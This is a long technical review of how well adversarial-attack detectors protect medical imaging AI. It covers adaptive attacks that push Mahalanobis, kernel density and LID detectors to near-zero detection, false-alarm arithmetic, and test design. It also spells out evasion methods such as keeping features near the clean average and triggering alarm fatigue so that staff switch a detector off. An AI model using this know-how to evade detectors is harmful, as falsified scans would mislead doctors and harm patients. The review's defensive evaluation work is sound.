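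Having a radiologist read every image can justify a lower detection rate for invisible noise, but not for inserted or erased tumours, which also fool the radiologist. Detection rates for FGSM or PGD noise are a poor guide to how well a detector catches these changes. The detector of Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, for example, checks whether random noise can reverse a finding, and a convincing fake tumour would probably produce a finding as stable as a real tumour would. A hospital that wants its detector to catch altered anatomy needs a separate detection rate for it, measured on images like those CT-GAN produces.

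## What happens to detection rates when the attack targets the detector

Carlini and Wagner broke detectors for handwritten digits and everyday photographs. Two groups have since done the same to detectors for medical images, even though Ma and colleagues had found attacks on medical images much easier to detect. Detectors that had caught practically every fixed attack caught few or none of the attacks designed to evade them.

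### Hiding an altered image among clean ones

Density-based detectors work because an ordinary attack moves an image's features far from those of clean images. Yao, He and colleagues (2020), in *A Hierarchical Feature Constraint to Camouflage Medical Adversarial Attacks*, designed an attack that misleads the diagnostic model while keeping the image's features close to those of clean images. They tested it on retinal photographs and chest X-rays. Yao, He and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Medical Image with Hierarchical Feature Hiding*, added brain CT scans to the tests.

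In the main tests, the attacker has a copy of the diagnostic model but doesn't know which detector the hospital uses, so the attack isn't tailored to any one detector. It changes each pixel by at most 1/256 of the intensity range.

The diagnostic models looked for diabetic eye disease in 3,663 retinal photographs, pneumonia in 5,863 chest X-rays and the cause of bleeding in 1,486 brain CT scans. Yao and colleagues trained each model on 80% of its images and discarded any of the other 20% that it misread. They trained the detectors on 70% of what was left and tested them on the rest, about 220 retinal photographs, 320 X-rays and 75 CT scans. Between 86% and 100% of the attacks changed the model's finding, and the test counted only those.

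Each detector's threshold flagged 10% of clean images, so flagging images at random at the same rate would catch 10% of attacks. The table shows the lowest and highest detection rates across four versions of the attack, each built on a different fixed attack.

| Detector | Fixed attacks, all images | Hidden attacks, retina | Hidden attacks, chest X-ray | Hidden attacks, brain CT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
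| Kernel density | 96.3–100% | 10.0–19.6% | 7.9–50.5% | 13.5–23.1% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 99.5–100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LID | 93.6–100% | 17.2–35.5% | 1.5–28.6% | 10.0–23.1% |
| Support vector machine on features | 99.1–100% | 0–27.3% | 0–2.3% | 34.5–54.3% |
| Neural network on features | 100% | 0.5–15.1% | 0–5.2% | Not reported |
| Random switching-off | 9.1–100% | 0–5.0% | 0% | 1.5–8.6% |

In one version on retinal photographs, the kernel density detector's rate fell from 96.3% to 10.0%, which is no better than random flagging. The Mahalanobis detector's rate fell from 100% to 0%.

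The table omits one published figure, a detection rate of 46.7% for the support vector machine on chest X-rays, because it contradicts the AUC of 8.9% published beside it. A detector that catches 46.7% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 10% catches at least as many at every higher false-alarm rate, so its AUC must be at least 42%.

### Altered images that look too normal

A detection rate of 0% is worse than chance, since flagging 10% of images at random would catch about 10% of the adversarial ones. The Mahalanobis detector's AUC fell to between 0% and 33%, depending on the images and the version of the attack. An AUC below 50% means the detector tended to rate adversarial images as more normal than clean ones.

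When the AUC is below 50%, the detector usually scores adversarial images as less suspicious than clean ones, and at 0% it scores every adversarial image as less suspicious than every clean one. Clean scans differ in anatomy, positioning and exposure, so their features are scattered around the average. The attack moved the features of the adversarial images closer to that average than those of the clean images were.

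An AUC far below 50% offers a hospital little protection, because it means that the attacker has more control over the score than the attack requires. The hospital could also flag images that look too normal, and if the AUC is 0%, reversing the detector's rule would separate attacked images from clean ones perfectly. But an attacker who learned of the new rule could aim for an ordinary score instead of an extremely good one, as Carlini and Wagner did when they aimed only for the median.

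### Why medical images are easier to hide

Yao and colleagues tested how far an attacker can move a model's features by changing each pixel by at most 1/256. For retinal photographs, they raised the average value in a late layer from 0.375 to 2.05, more than fivefold. For CIFAR-10 photographs, with the same limit on pixel changes, they raised it only from 0.19 to 0.26.

An ordinary attack on a medical model makes poor use of this freedom. Yao and colleagues proved that when a model chooses between two findings, every step of the attack pushes each feature in the last hidden layer in the same direction. The features end up far outside the normal range, where a detector easily finds them. An attacker who accounts for the detector can use the same freedom to keep the features within the normal range.

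The comparison with photographs mostly supports this. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/256, hiding the features lowered the Mahalanobis detector's AUC from 91.4% to 82.7% and the neural network's from 99.8% to 87.3%. On chest X-rays, with an eighth of that budget, it lowered the Mahalanobis detector's AUC from 100% to 0% and the neural network's from 100% to 31.8%. Kernel density was the exception, with a lower AUC on the photographs (30.1%) than on the X-rays (71.3%).

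A larger budget also makes fixed attacks easier to detect and hidden attacks harder to detect. When Yao and colleagues doubled the budget on CIFAR-10, the kernel density detector's AUC rose from 76.4% to 87.5% against a fixed attack but fell from 30.1% to 24.0% against the hidden one. Joel and colleagues' finding that detectors do better on larger changes may therefore hold only for fixed attacks, since an adaptive attacker can use the extra budget to hide the attack.

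Yao and colleagues also compared their general attack with attacks that each target a single detector. On retinal photographs, the attack aimed at kernel density lowered that detector's AUC to 51.6%, while the general attack lowered it only to 74.2%. A hospital that relied on kernel density alone could therefore do even worse than the table suggests. But the attack aimed at LID left LID's AUC at 93.4%, while the general attack lowered it to 78.3%. Anyone who tested LID only against the attack made for it would have concluded that it was robust. Tramèr and colleagues found this mistake behind many published defences.

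### Direct attacks on two medical detectors

Levy and colleagues attacked five published medical defences, two of which include detectors. One is Li and Zhu's detector for chest X-rays, which also uses the Mahalanobis distance. Levy and colleagues set it to flag 5% of clean scans and attacked it with images that mislead the model but have features close to the average for clean scans. They kept the changes to the images within the limit Li and Zhu had used.

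The detector's AUC fell from 96.9% against the original fixed attack to 0% against the adaptive one. Accuracy with the detector in place, which counts flagged attacks as correct, fell from 90.4% to 4%. Without the detector, the fixed attack had reduced the model's accuracy to zero, so the 90.4% must consist almost entirely of flagged images. The 4% under the adaptive attack probably consists of images the model still classified correctly, because a detector with an AUC of 0% can catch practically no attacks at a 5% false-alarm rate.

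The other defence, by Li, Pan and Zhu, combines a mixture of Gaussians with a model retrained on altered images. Levy and colleagues measured the combined accuracy of the model and detector:

| Images | Clean | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 79.5% | 45.4% | 19.4% |
| Retinal cross-sections | 99% | 52.1% | 14.1% |

This defence held up slightly better, which Levy and colleagues say is because its gradients are harder to compute. If so, the remaining 14% to 19% may reflect the difficulty of the search, and a more skilled attacker could lower it further. Even the fixed attack had roughly halved the accuracy, so the defence was never close to the standard a hospital would want.

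Levy and colleagues had to rebuild the defences themselves, which could have made them weaker than the originals. But both rebuilt detectors performed about as well as the published versions against the original attacks.

The evidence against detectors that measure the Mahalanobis distance in a model's inner layers is conclusive. Yao et al. and Levy et al. used different attacks and X-ray collections, and both reduced the AUC to zero or nearly zero. Vashagh and Razavi-Far found the same on everyday images, where a simplified Mahalanobis detector caught at most 1.4% of attacks aimed at it, at a 5% false-alarm rate. Small test sets or differences between hospitals can't explain why performance fell from nearly 100% to nearly zero in all these experiments.

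The medical tests rule out detection rates near the published ones for kernel density and LID, but they don't establish how low the true rates are. Kernel density caught 50.5% of one version of the attack on chest X-rays, and LID caught up to 35.5% on retinal photographs. Since the attacker in those tests didn't know the detector, an attack tailored to it might well have evaded detection more often.

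Neither group attacked a detector that adds noise to the image, like the one by Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska. The most similar detector they tested switches off random parts of the model. On brain CT, it caught every fixed attack but at most 8.6% of the hidden ones, even though the hidden attacks did not target it. This is a bad sign for methods that rely on randomness, but it doesn't show that noise-based detectors would also fail, because noise in the image affects the model differently from switching off parts of it.

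### Attackers without the model's parameters

Yao and colleagues tested whether an attacker can hide an image without having the hospital's diagnostic model. Their attacker knows the model's architecture but not its parameters, and so builds the attack on a substitute. They allowed changes of 4/256, four times the earlier budget, and reported only AUC. The table shows the results when both models were ResNet-50 networks. In each pair, the first figure is for a fixed attack and the second is for the hidden one.

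| | Retina | Chest X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel density, AUC | 98.7% / 78.0% | 92.6% / 89.4% |
| Mahalanobis distance, AUC | 100% / 9.1% | 95.4% / 85.9% |
| LID, AUC | 99.5% / 68.0% | 79.5% / 71.5% |
| Support vector machine, AUC | 92.1% / 16.9% | 24.1% / 11.4% |
| Neural network, AUC | 100% / 43.8% | 99.5% / 79.5% |
| Attacks that changed the finding | 83.2% / 68.2% | 85.8% / 76.4% |

The hospital was somewhat safer when the attacker did not have its model. Fewer attacks changed the finding, and on chest X-rays the performance of most detectors fell much less than when the attacker had the model. But this protection was unreliable. With a different standard network, VGG-16, the Mahalanobis detector's AUC on chest X-rays fell from 89.2% to 8.6%, and 88.9% of the hidden attacks changed the finding. A hospital has no obvious way to tell in advance which case its own model resembles.

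Yao and colleagues gave the attacker an advantage by training the substitute on the same images as the hospital's model, while a real attacker might have only public images. But they tested only one kind of transferred attack, and a more determined attacker could do better. Levy and colleagues showed this with a defence that removes noise from X-rays instead of flagging them. Its developers had claimed protection only against attackers with limited knowledge, and accuracy under the developers' own attack was 43.2%. Levy and colleagues reduced accuracy to 3% by attacking through several substitutes. Their attacker knew the design of the defence but had no access to the trained model.

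An attacker with limited knowledge is less likely to succeed, but that doesn't reliably protect the hospital. The results are AUCs, so they don't establish a specific detection rate for such attackers.

### A detector trained on attacks against itself

Some of the researchers behind the hidden attack also proposed a defence against it in *Medical Aegis* (Yao, He and Zhou, 2021). They trained a detector on adversarial images made to evade it, and updated both the attacks and the detector during training. The system also compresses each image as a JPEG before passing it to the model, which removes some of the fine detail that an attacker relies on.

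Their detector uses features from both the early and late layers of the diagnostic model, because an attacker has less control over the early ones. With a budget of 4/256 on retinal photographs, they could raise the average feature value by 481% in the last hidden layer but by only 7% in the earliest layer they tested. Strong JPEG compression reduced the last-layer increase to 54%. Against an attacker who knew the detector's parameters, a detector trained on a single early layer had an AUC of 99.9%, compared with 41.9% for one trained on a single late layer.

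Yao and colleagues allowed changes of up to 16/256, far more than in the tests of the older detectors. Against attackers who knew everything about the defence, the detector had an AUC of 90.2% to 92.7% without compression and 98.7% to 100% with it.

The difference between these two results is larger than it looks. If a detector catches a share T of attacks at a 10% false-alarm rate, its AUC can be at most 0.1 × T + 0.9, the value it would have if it caught every attack at all higher false-alarm rates. An AUC of 90.2% therefore guarantees only that the detector catches at least 2% of attacks at a 10% false-alarm rate, although the true share is probably much higher. An AUC of 98.7% guarantees at least 87%. If the attacks were strong enough, the full system would be an exception to the falls seen elsewhere.

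The published results give reasons to doubt that the informed attacks were as strong as possible. An informed attacker can always use an attack that ignores the detector, so the best informed attack should do at least as well as a fixed one. Yet the full system's AUC on retinal photographs was 92.3% against a fixed Carlini-Wagner attack, lower than against any informed attack. The fixed attack limited the overall change to the image, while the informed attacks used a different kind of limit, so the results aren't strictly comparable, but a real attacker can choose whichever limit works better. Yao and colleagues suggest that the detector may have become too specialized in the adaptive attacks used to train it. The informed attacks in the test closely resembled those.

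The claim is also very strong because, if no better attack exists, Tramèr's theorem implies that some classifier can withstand changes of 8/256 to these images almost perfectly, while ordinary medical models fail at 1/256 or less. All the figures come from the developers' own attacks, and an attack designed by another group would be a more demanding test.

### Newer detectors for everyday images

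In *Learning to Verify*, a second model that checks the first one's answers caught 39% to 47% of adaptive PGD attacks at a 5% false-alarm rate. It did about equally well against two related attacks that it hadn't seen in training. Nearly all of this performance came from training on adaptive attacks, without which the AUC on CIFAR-10 fell from 81.7% to 1.0%.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far also attacked two older detectors that rely on the diagnostic model's confidence or a related score. At a 5% false-alarm rate, these caught at most 2.4% of the attacks aimed at them. Babuc's medical detector also relies on the model's confidence, combined with the model's sensitivity to small changes. An attacker can probably neutralize the confidence part, and the detection rate would then depend on the sensitivity part, which these tests don't cover.

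The gap between the 39% to 47% in this study and the minimum of 87% implied for Medical Aegis is hard to explain. The false-alarm rates differ, and deciding whether an X-ray shows pneumonia may be easier than recognizing ten kinds of object. Medical Aegis also uses compression and the early layers, which the second model does not. But Yao and colleagues found that most of the older detectors fell further on X-rays than on CIFAR-10, even though the X-ray attacks had a much smaller budget. A weak test of Medical Aegis explains the gap at least as plausibly as a better detector does.

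Two studies by Vashagh and Razavi-Far show how much a detector's AUC depends on the attack. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* describes a detector that compares each image with many short text descriptions and looks for unusual patterns of similarity. With one model on CIFAR-10, its AUC was 98.9% to 99.9% against three fixed attacks and 76.9% to 82.4% when the attacks took the detector into account. The same study reports an AUC of 74.1% for a Mahalanobis detector under a PGD attack aimed at it. In *Learning to Verify*, a simplified version of the Mahalanobis detector had an AUC of 0.6% on the same dataset. The protected models were different, but a gap this large suggests that the PGD attack in the first study was much weaker. AI agents that can write and run research code have probably made adaptive testing less work, though none of these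 experiments measured this.

*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests a batch of images together. It compares the spread of the batch's features, and how those features respond to random noise, with the same measures for known clean images. It flags about 5% of clean batches. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 4/255 and batches of ten images, it flagged every batch altered by a fixed attack and 81.8% of batches altered by an attack that targeted the detector. With batches of 20, the detection rate for the targeted attack rose to 99.8%.

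These are among the best results for any detector against adaptive attacks, but they apply to batches in which every image was altered. In a test with a fixed attack and batches of 50, the method flagged 90% of batches with 20 altered images but only 35% of those with 10. An adaptive attacker who altered only some of the images would presumably be even harder to catch.

Batch testing would be suited to detecting an intruder who alters a whole day's scans in a hospital's PACS. It would help little when only one patient's scan is altered, and a flagged batch doesn't show which scans to read again. Zhou and colleagues also note that the test can react to harmless changes, so a new scanner or a different mix of patients could trigger it.

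## How many false alarms are tolerable when attacks are rare

Almost every scan in a hospital is unaltered, so a detector with a low false-alarm rate can still raise far more false alarms than true ones. How many a hospital can tolerate depends on how rare attacks are, the consequences of each false alarm, and whether staff keep acting on alarms when nearly all of them are false.

### The share of alarms that are true

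Alarm precision follows from Bayes' rule, which turns the chance of an alarm given an attack into the chance of an attack given an alarm:

precision = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

Here π is the attack prevalence, s is the detection rate, and f is the false-alarm rate. The numerator is the share of all scans that are both adversarial and flagged, and the denominator is the share of all scans that are flagged.

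Suppose a hospital's diagnostic model reads 100,000 scans a year and attackers alter 10 of them, an attack prevalence of 1 in 10,000. If the detector matches the average performance that Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska report (s = 94.8%, f = 3.0%), it catches 9 or 10 of the altered scans. It also flags 3% of the other 99,990, which makes about 3,000 false alarms. The precision is 9.48 / 3,009, or about 0.3%.

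Half of all alarms are true when πs equals (1 − π)f, so f would have to be πs / (1 − π), or about 1 in 10,500 for this hospital. The detector's actual false-alarm rate is 316 times as high. The table shows the required rate for other prevalences.

| Attack prevalence | Altered scans per 100,000 | Precision at f = 3.0% | False-alarm rate at which half of alarms are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 24% | 1 in 104 |
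| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 0.3% | 1 in 10,500 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 0.003% | 1 in 1,050,000 |

Raising the detection rate hardly improves precision. If the detector caught every attack, precision at a prevalence of 1 in 10,000 would rise only from 0.32% to 0.33%, while a tenfold cut in false alarms would raise it to 3%. But if an adaptive attack lowered the detection rate to 40%, precision would drop to 0.13%, and the number of false alarms would stay the same.

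Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, analyzed the same problem in software that detects break-ins on computer networks. The base-rate fallacy is judging an alarm by the test's accuracy while ignoring how rare the event is. His example was a small network that logs a million records a day, of which 20 come from intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be true. Several of the intrusion detectors he reviewed had rates 10 to 1,000 times too high for this. The medical detectors with stated operating points flag 2% to 5% of clean scans, which is roughly 200 to 500 times the example hospital's limit.

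More than twenty years later, *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) still found that researchers had no clear understanding of what a low false-alarm rate is. No single figure could define one, because the rate that counts as low depends on how common attacks are.

Laboratory tests that use as many adversarial images as clean ones understate the share of alarms that would be false when attacks are rare. Li and Zhu's detector had an F1 score of 0.975 on 1,000 images of each kind. Its F1 score would be 0.004 if 1 in 10,000 images were adversarial and its detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends reporting precision for rare events, but warns that precision is misleading if the test contains too many of them. It also recommends discussing how much work the false alarms would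 cause.

About 97,000 scans pass the detector each year, and an average of 0.5 of them are adversarial, so the chance that a passed scan is adversarial is about 1 in 187,000. That chance is low mostly because attacks are rare. It was only 1 in 10,000 before the detector ran.

### When an alarm is worth acting on

A precision of 0.3% sounds hopeless, but it may be acceptable if a false alarm costs little and a missed attack costs a great deal. Let C_F be the cost of acting on a false alarm and C_M the harm that acting on a true alarm prevents. Acting on alarms pays, on average, when the harm prevented exceeds the cost of the false alarms:

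πs × C_M > (1 − π)f × C_F

Rearranging this gives a condition on the detector:

s / f > ((1 − π) / π) × (C_F / C_M)

Doctors call s / f the positive likelihood ratio, which measures how much an alarm raises the odds of an attack. In the example it is 94.8 / 3.0, or 31.6. There are 9,999 clean scans for every adversarial one, so a miss must be at least 9,999 / 31.6, or about 316, times as bad as a false alarm. This is the same factor as before because requiring half of all alarms to be true amounts to treating a false alarm and a miss as equally bad.

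Whether a miss is that much worse than a false alarm depends largely on how the hospital responds to an alarm. If a radiologist takes five minutes to read each flagged scan without the model's help, the 3,000 false alarms take 250 hours a year, or about 26 hours for each attack caught. Many hospitals might accept that to prevent a wrong cancer diagnosis. At a prevalence of one in a million, each attack caught would take about 2,600 hours, well over a year of one radiologist's working time. If the hospital instead ordered a new CT scan after every alarm, it would irradiate 316 patients unnecessarily for each attack caught, even at a prevalence of 1 in 10,000.

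C_M includes only the harm that the response prevents. If the attacker inserts a tumour that also fools the radiologist, acting on the alarm prevents no harm. A response that works half the time doubles the required cost ratio to about 630.

The rule determines whether a detector is worth using at a given operating point. Choosing between two operating points requires comparing the extra attacks caught with the extra false alarms. Suppose a stricter threshold gave the same detector a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate. It would be worth using if a miss were at least 111 times as bad as a false alarm. Loosening the threshold to raise these rates to 94.8% and 3.0% would catch about one more attack every two years and add 2,000 false alarms a year. That change is worthwhile only if a miss is at least about 4,200 times as bad as a false alarm. A hospital that puts the ratio at 1,000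 should therefore keep the stricter threshold, although both operating points satisfy the rule.

### Screening, emergency triage and autonomous reading

In a screening programme where radiologists read every image anyway, a false alarm may only remove the model's second opinion. Few participants are ill, and a wait of a day or two rarely harms them. A false alarm does more harm if the hospital calls people back for new images. The invitation alone can frighten them, and a repeat mammogram, unlike a repeat retinal photograph, exposes them to ionizing radiation. The hospital should therefore take new images only if a fresh copy of the file and a radiologist's unaided reading have failed to resolve the alarm.

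In emergency triage, a false alarm can delay urgent treatment. Suppose that 2% of the hospital's scans show something urgent, such as a brain haemorrhage, and that a flagged scan loses any priority the model gave it. About 60 of the 3,000 false alarms each year would then be for urgent patients. The detector catches only 9 or 10 attacks, so it would delay more urgent patients than it protected.

The hospital can avoid most of this harm by moving flagged scans to the front of the queue, where they would add about eight readings a day. The detector's running time matters too. The radiologist Renato Cuocolo warns that safeguards such as watermarking can slow time-sensitive imaging (Behrends, 2026, *Poisoned pixels, phishing, prompt injection*). Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska's detector adds noise to the scan and runs the diagnostic model again, which may take only seconds but has to fit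 into the same few minutes.

Some evidence suggests how long a missed finding can go unnoticed. Clinical Services Journal's *AI-driven technology does not speed up lung cancer diagnosis* describes 53 cases in which an AI system flagged a chest X-ray as abnormal but the radiologist's report did not. These patients waited a median of 106 days for their cancer diagnosis, longer than when the AI and the radiologist agreed. The images had not been attacked, and the 106 days are the total wait, not the added delay.

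As a rough upper figure, though, suppose an undetected attack delays a diagnosis by 106 days. If each false alarm delays a report by one day, a miss causes 106 times as much delay as a false alarm, which is less than the required 316. If the hospital reads flagged scans within an hour, the ratio is about 2,500, and acting on the alarms prevents more delay than it causes. This calculation treats all delays as equal, but a day's delay is usually worse for someone with cancer than for someone who is healthy, so it understates the case for acting.

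Missed attacks are most serious in autonomous reading, because no radiologist looks at the scans that pass. False alarms are also serious if the clinic has no specialist and has to send the patient elsewhere. But a clinic using such a system already accepts some unnecessary referrals. IDx-DR, which checks retinal photographs without a specialist, had a specificity of 90.7% in its trial, so it wrongly referred about 9.3% of people without the disease. Adding a detector with a 3% false-alarm rate, which is hundreds of times too high by Axelsson's standard, would raise that to about 12% if the two kinds of error are independent, an increase of less than a third.

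### Staff who stop believing the alarm

The cost rule assumes that people act on every alarm, which Axelsson doubted. He found no experiments on this in computer security, but drew on research into the operators of power stations, paper mills, steel mills and large ships. That research suggested to him that most operators would lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings were false, and in the example hospital 99.7% are false.

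Frequent false alarms from bedside monitors make hospital staff slower to respond, a problem known as alarm fatigue. Nobody seems to have measured this effect for detectors of adversarial images. It could be large, because ignoring a correct alarm has the same result as missing the attack. If staff dismiss nine alarms in ten without checking and use the model's finding anyway, a detection rate of 94.8% falls to 9.5% in practice.

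By contrast, *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022), a study of malicious computer commands, favors extra false alarms, which analysts can sift, over missed attacks. It does so even though its detector produced many more false alarms than the developers had expected. That preference suits a hospital only if somebody can sift the alarms reliably. An analyst can investigate what a suspicious command did, but a radiologist usually can't rule out an attack by looking at the scan.

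Software could screen some of the alarms instead. When the detector flags a scan, the software could fetch the original from the scanner or a protected archive and compare the two files. If the pixels differ and ordinary processing doesn't explain the difference, the alarm deserves an investigation. If they match, the hospital can rule out tampering on the way to the model, though not at the scanner. The other flagged scans could go straight to a radiologist's ordinary worklist, with the model's finding automatically withheld. The alarm would then protect the patient even if nobody believed it, so the tolerable number of false alarms would depend more on how many scans radiologists can read than on whether they trust the detector.

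An attacker may also exploit staff's distrust of the detector's alarms. Axelsson cites old advice that burglars should strike during normal working hours, when guards are used to false alarms and respond less carefully. Someone with access to the PACS could create that distrust by adding harmless noise that triggers the detector to hundreds of scans, until the hospital raised the threshold or switched the detector off.

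### New scanners and unusual patients

A false-alarm rate measured in a laboratory applies to clean images like those in the test. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska set the threshold by the same rule for 36 combinations of attack, diagnostic model and image type, but their false-alarm rates ranged from 0.9% to 5.9%. In the example hospital, those rates would produce between 900 and 5,900 false alarms a year.

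A new scanner, a software update or a different X-ray technique can change the numbers inside the diagnostic model without changing what the image shows. If the detector's scores for clean scans follow a bell curve and the threshold is two standard deviations above the average, about 2.3% of clean scans raise an alarm. If a new scanner raises all scores by one standard deviation, that share rises sevenfold, to 15.9%.

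With a stricter threshold, the same shift raises the false-alarm rate by a larger factor. To bring false alarms down to 1 in 10,500, the hospital would have to set the threshold about 3.7 standard deviations above the average score. The shift would then raise the rate to about 1 in 300, more than thirty times as high. Real scores may not follow a bell curve, and if unusual scans are more common than the curve predicts, the rate would be above 1 in 10,500 even before the scanner changed.

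Tests that vary only the attacks can't measure how false alarms change when the harmless inputs change. Axelsson described an evaluation of intrusion detectors for the US defence research agency DARPA, in which detection rates fell sharply on unfamiliar attacks but false alarms did not rise to match. He suspected this was because the harmless network traffic in the test resembled the traffic in the training data. Most tests of medical detectors likewise take their clean training and test images from one collection. In a different field, a detector in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) flagged 12% of ordinary harmless runs of AI agents but 39% of a harder set of harmless runs.

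Some patients may repeatedly set off false alarms. An implant, a rare disease or unusual anatomy can make a patient's scan differ from those used to set the threshold. A repeat scan will have the same features and would probably set off the alarm again. A second alarm is therefore weaker evidence of an attack than it seems, and the hospital should compare the flagged scan with the patient's earlier ones before repeating it.

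*Base-Rate Fallacy Redux* argues that researchers should study false alarms as closely as correct detections. A hospital would do this by recording the scanner, examination and kind of patient for each false alarm. If most came from one new scanner, resetting the detector's threshold for that scanner could remove them without weakening detection on the others.

### What is known about real attacks

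The example's prevalence of 1 in 10,000 is an assumption that no published data can replace. There seems to be no confirmed case of an attacker altering a medical image in a hospital to change a diagnosis. A 2019 review, *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence*, called adversarial attacks "somewhat theoretical at present", and a later news report, Inside Telecom's *Hacked images can fool algorithms that detect cancer*, reported that there were no known real cases involving tampered mammograms.

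The records had not improved much by September 2026. *Radiology vs. ransomware* (Keen, 2026) quotes Po-Hao Chen, chair of the security committee of the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine, as saying that no published data exists on successful attacks against hospital radiology departments specifically. He also says that such attacks have increased exponentially since 2000, which must be an impression or come from unpublished data.

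The website AI Security Wire claims in its *Incident Report* (2026) that an estimated 340 to 400 chest X-rays at an English hospital trust contained adversarial noise. The report doesn't name the trust or the vendor, and no trust, regulator or news organization appears to have confirmed it, so it can't count as a recorded attack.

Break-ins, by contrast, are well documented. Keen cites FBI figures of 460 ransomware attacks and 182 data breaches at American healthcare organizations in 2025. AuntMinnie reports breaches affecting 348,118 patients of two imaging practices in the Pacific Northwest and more than 1.4 million clients of a radiology group in Richmond. According to *Navigating the unseen peril*, the US health department linked weaknesses in imaging servers to more than 275 million unsecured images.

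These figures show that outsiders often reach medical data, but not how often they alter it. An attacker who can copy an image needs further access to tamper with it, either permission to change the file or a position on the network from which to replace it in transit. In a covert penetration test, researchers intercepted and manipulated CT scans on an active hospital network, so the attack is feasible, but the test did not measure how often it happens.

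The lack of confirmed cases is also weak evidence that none have occurred. A wrong finding caused by adversarial noise looks like one of the model's ordinary mistakes, and most radiologists who had no reason to expect wholly artificial X-rays failed to notice even those. Intruders can also stay hidden for some time. Behrends describes how malware spread through the Irish health service's network for several weeks in 2021. The hospitals found out only when it encrypted their data, and an attacker who alters a few scans would not need to reveal the intrusion that way.

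A hospital could get better evidence by comparing scans with protected originals, or by checking the scanners' digital signatures. If it compared 30,000 randomly chosen scans and found no tampering, it could be 95% confident that attackers had altered fewer than about 1 in 10,000 of the scans from that period. This holds only if the check can detect any change made after the scanner stored the original, and it would miss earlier changes. No hospital seems to have published such a comparison.

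Any single precision figure is a guess until someone measures how often medical images are attacked. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which concerns fraud with fake voices and video, recommends calculating precision over a plausible range of attack frequencies. For medical images, that range is very wide and may include frequencies well below one in a million.

### Prevalence depends on the attackers

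Attackers choose their victims, so the average attack rate over all scans may apply to very few of them. Levy and colleagues list several motives, including an insurance payout, a ransom, revenge or political harm, and faster treatment for the attacker's own injury. *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* adds better-looking results in a clinical trial. In The Straits Times' *Fake X-rays created by AI fool radiologists*, the radiologist Mickael Tordjman warns of lawsuits based on invented fractures. All of these motives except ransom and general disruption give attackers a reason to target particular patients or groups.

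Insurance fraud already happens on a large scale without altered images. Wang (2024), in *Wuxi hospital accused of rampant fraud*, reports that Chinese investigators suspect a hospital of illegally using nearly 22.3 million yuan of insurance money, about half of it obtained with fabricated medical records. The report doesn't mention tampering with scans, but it suggests that some attackers may be hospital staff with authorized access to its files.

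A hospital can reduce false alarms by screening only the scans that an attacker has most reason to alter. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* suggests the same approach for high-value decisions, where a larger share of the checked cases will be attacks. If 5,000 of the example hospital's scans support insurance or legal claims, and 8 of the 10 attacks are among them, screening only those scans would reduce false alarms from 3,000 to about 150 and raise precision to almost 5%. The other two attacks would go unchecked, and an attacker who learned which scans the hospital screened could choose a patient outside that group.

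Prevalence also changes over time. If all 10 of the year's attacks happened on one day, with 274 scans, about 17 alarms would go off that day and more than half of them would be true. All the alarms on the remaining days of the year would be false. The hospital normally gets about eight alarms a day. If false alarms are independent and the workload is steady, chance alone would produce 17 or more on only one or two days a year, so investigating those days would take little effort.

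Counting alarms in this way is a compromise between acting on every alarm, which is too expensive when attackers are rare, and ignoring alarms, which makes the detector useless. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes this problem in computer security. Counting would not help a single targeted patient, because one more alarm would not stand out from the usual eight.

In AuntMinnieEurope's *When your AI reads the ransom note*, Cuocolo imagines a future attack in which a criminal corrupts a small percentage of a hospital's data and demands money for a list of the uncorrupted files. Such an attack would change the prevalence overnight. If it altered 1% of the scans, about a quarter of the example detector's alarms would be true, and the hospital would have good reason to act on all of them, even though the same alarms might not have been worth investigating the day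 before. A hospital could plan for this by keeping a second, looser threshold ready for use after a known break-in.

The detector can also change the prevalence of attacks. If it is hard to evade, attackers may give up or choose another hospital, and its precision will fall towards zero because it has deterred them. If attackers can evade it easily, they may keep attacking without setting it off, and nearly every alarm will again be false. The same will be true at a hospital that nobody wants to attack. After a year with 3,000 false alarms and no true ones, a hospital can't tell from the alarm log alone which of these cases it is in.

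## What a test must contain to support a stated rate

A hospital's alarm log doesn't record the attacks that passed, so a detection rate has to come from a test in which somebody alters images on purpose and counts how many the detector flags. A sound test has five steps:

1. State what the attacker wants, knows and may change.
2. Set the threshold on clean images that the rest of the test doesn't use.
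3. Freeze the diagnostic model, the detector and the threshold.
4. Attack the model and the detector together.
5. Report the detection rate and the false-alarm rate at the frozen threshold, each with a confidence limit.

### The reasons for each step

The description of the attacker comes first. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), the main published guidelines for such tests, points out that a claim without one is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. In radiology, the attacker's goal might be to hide a collapsed lung or to fake one, and a detector may be better at catching one than the other. If the testers chose the perturbation budget after the test, they could pick the one at which the detector did best.

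The guidelines assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. A defender may keep something secret only if it is easy to replace and attackers can't work it out by submitting images. Random noise drawn afresh for each image qualifies, but the threshold probably doesn't, because someone who can submit images and see the alarms could find it by gradually strengthening an alteration.

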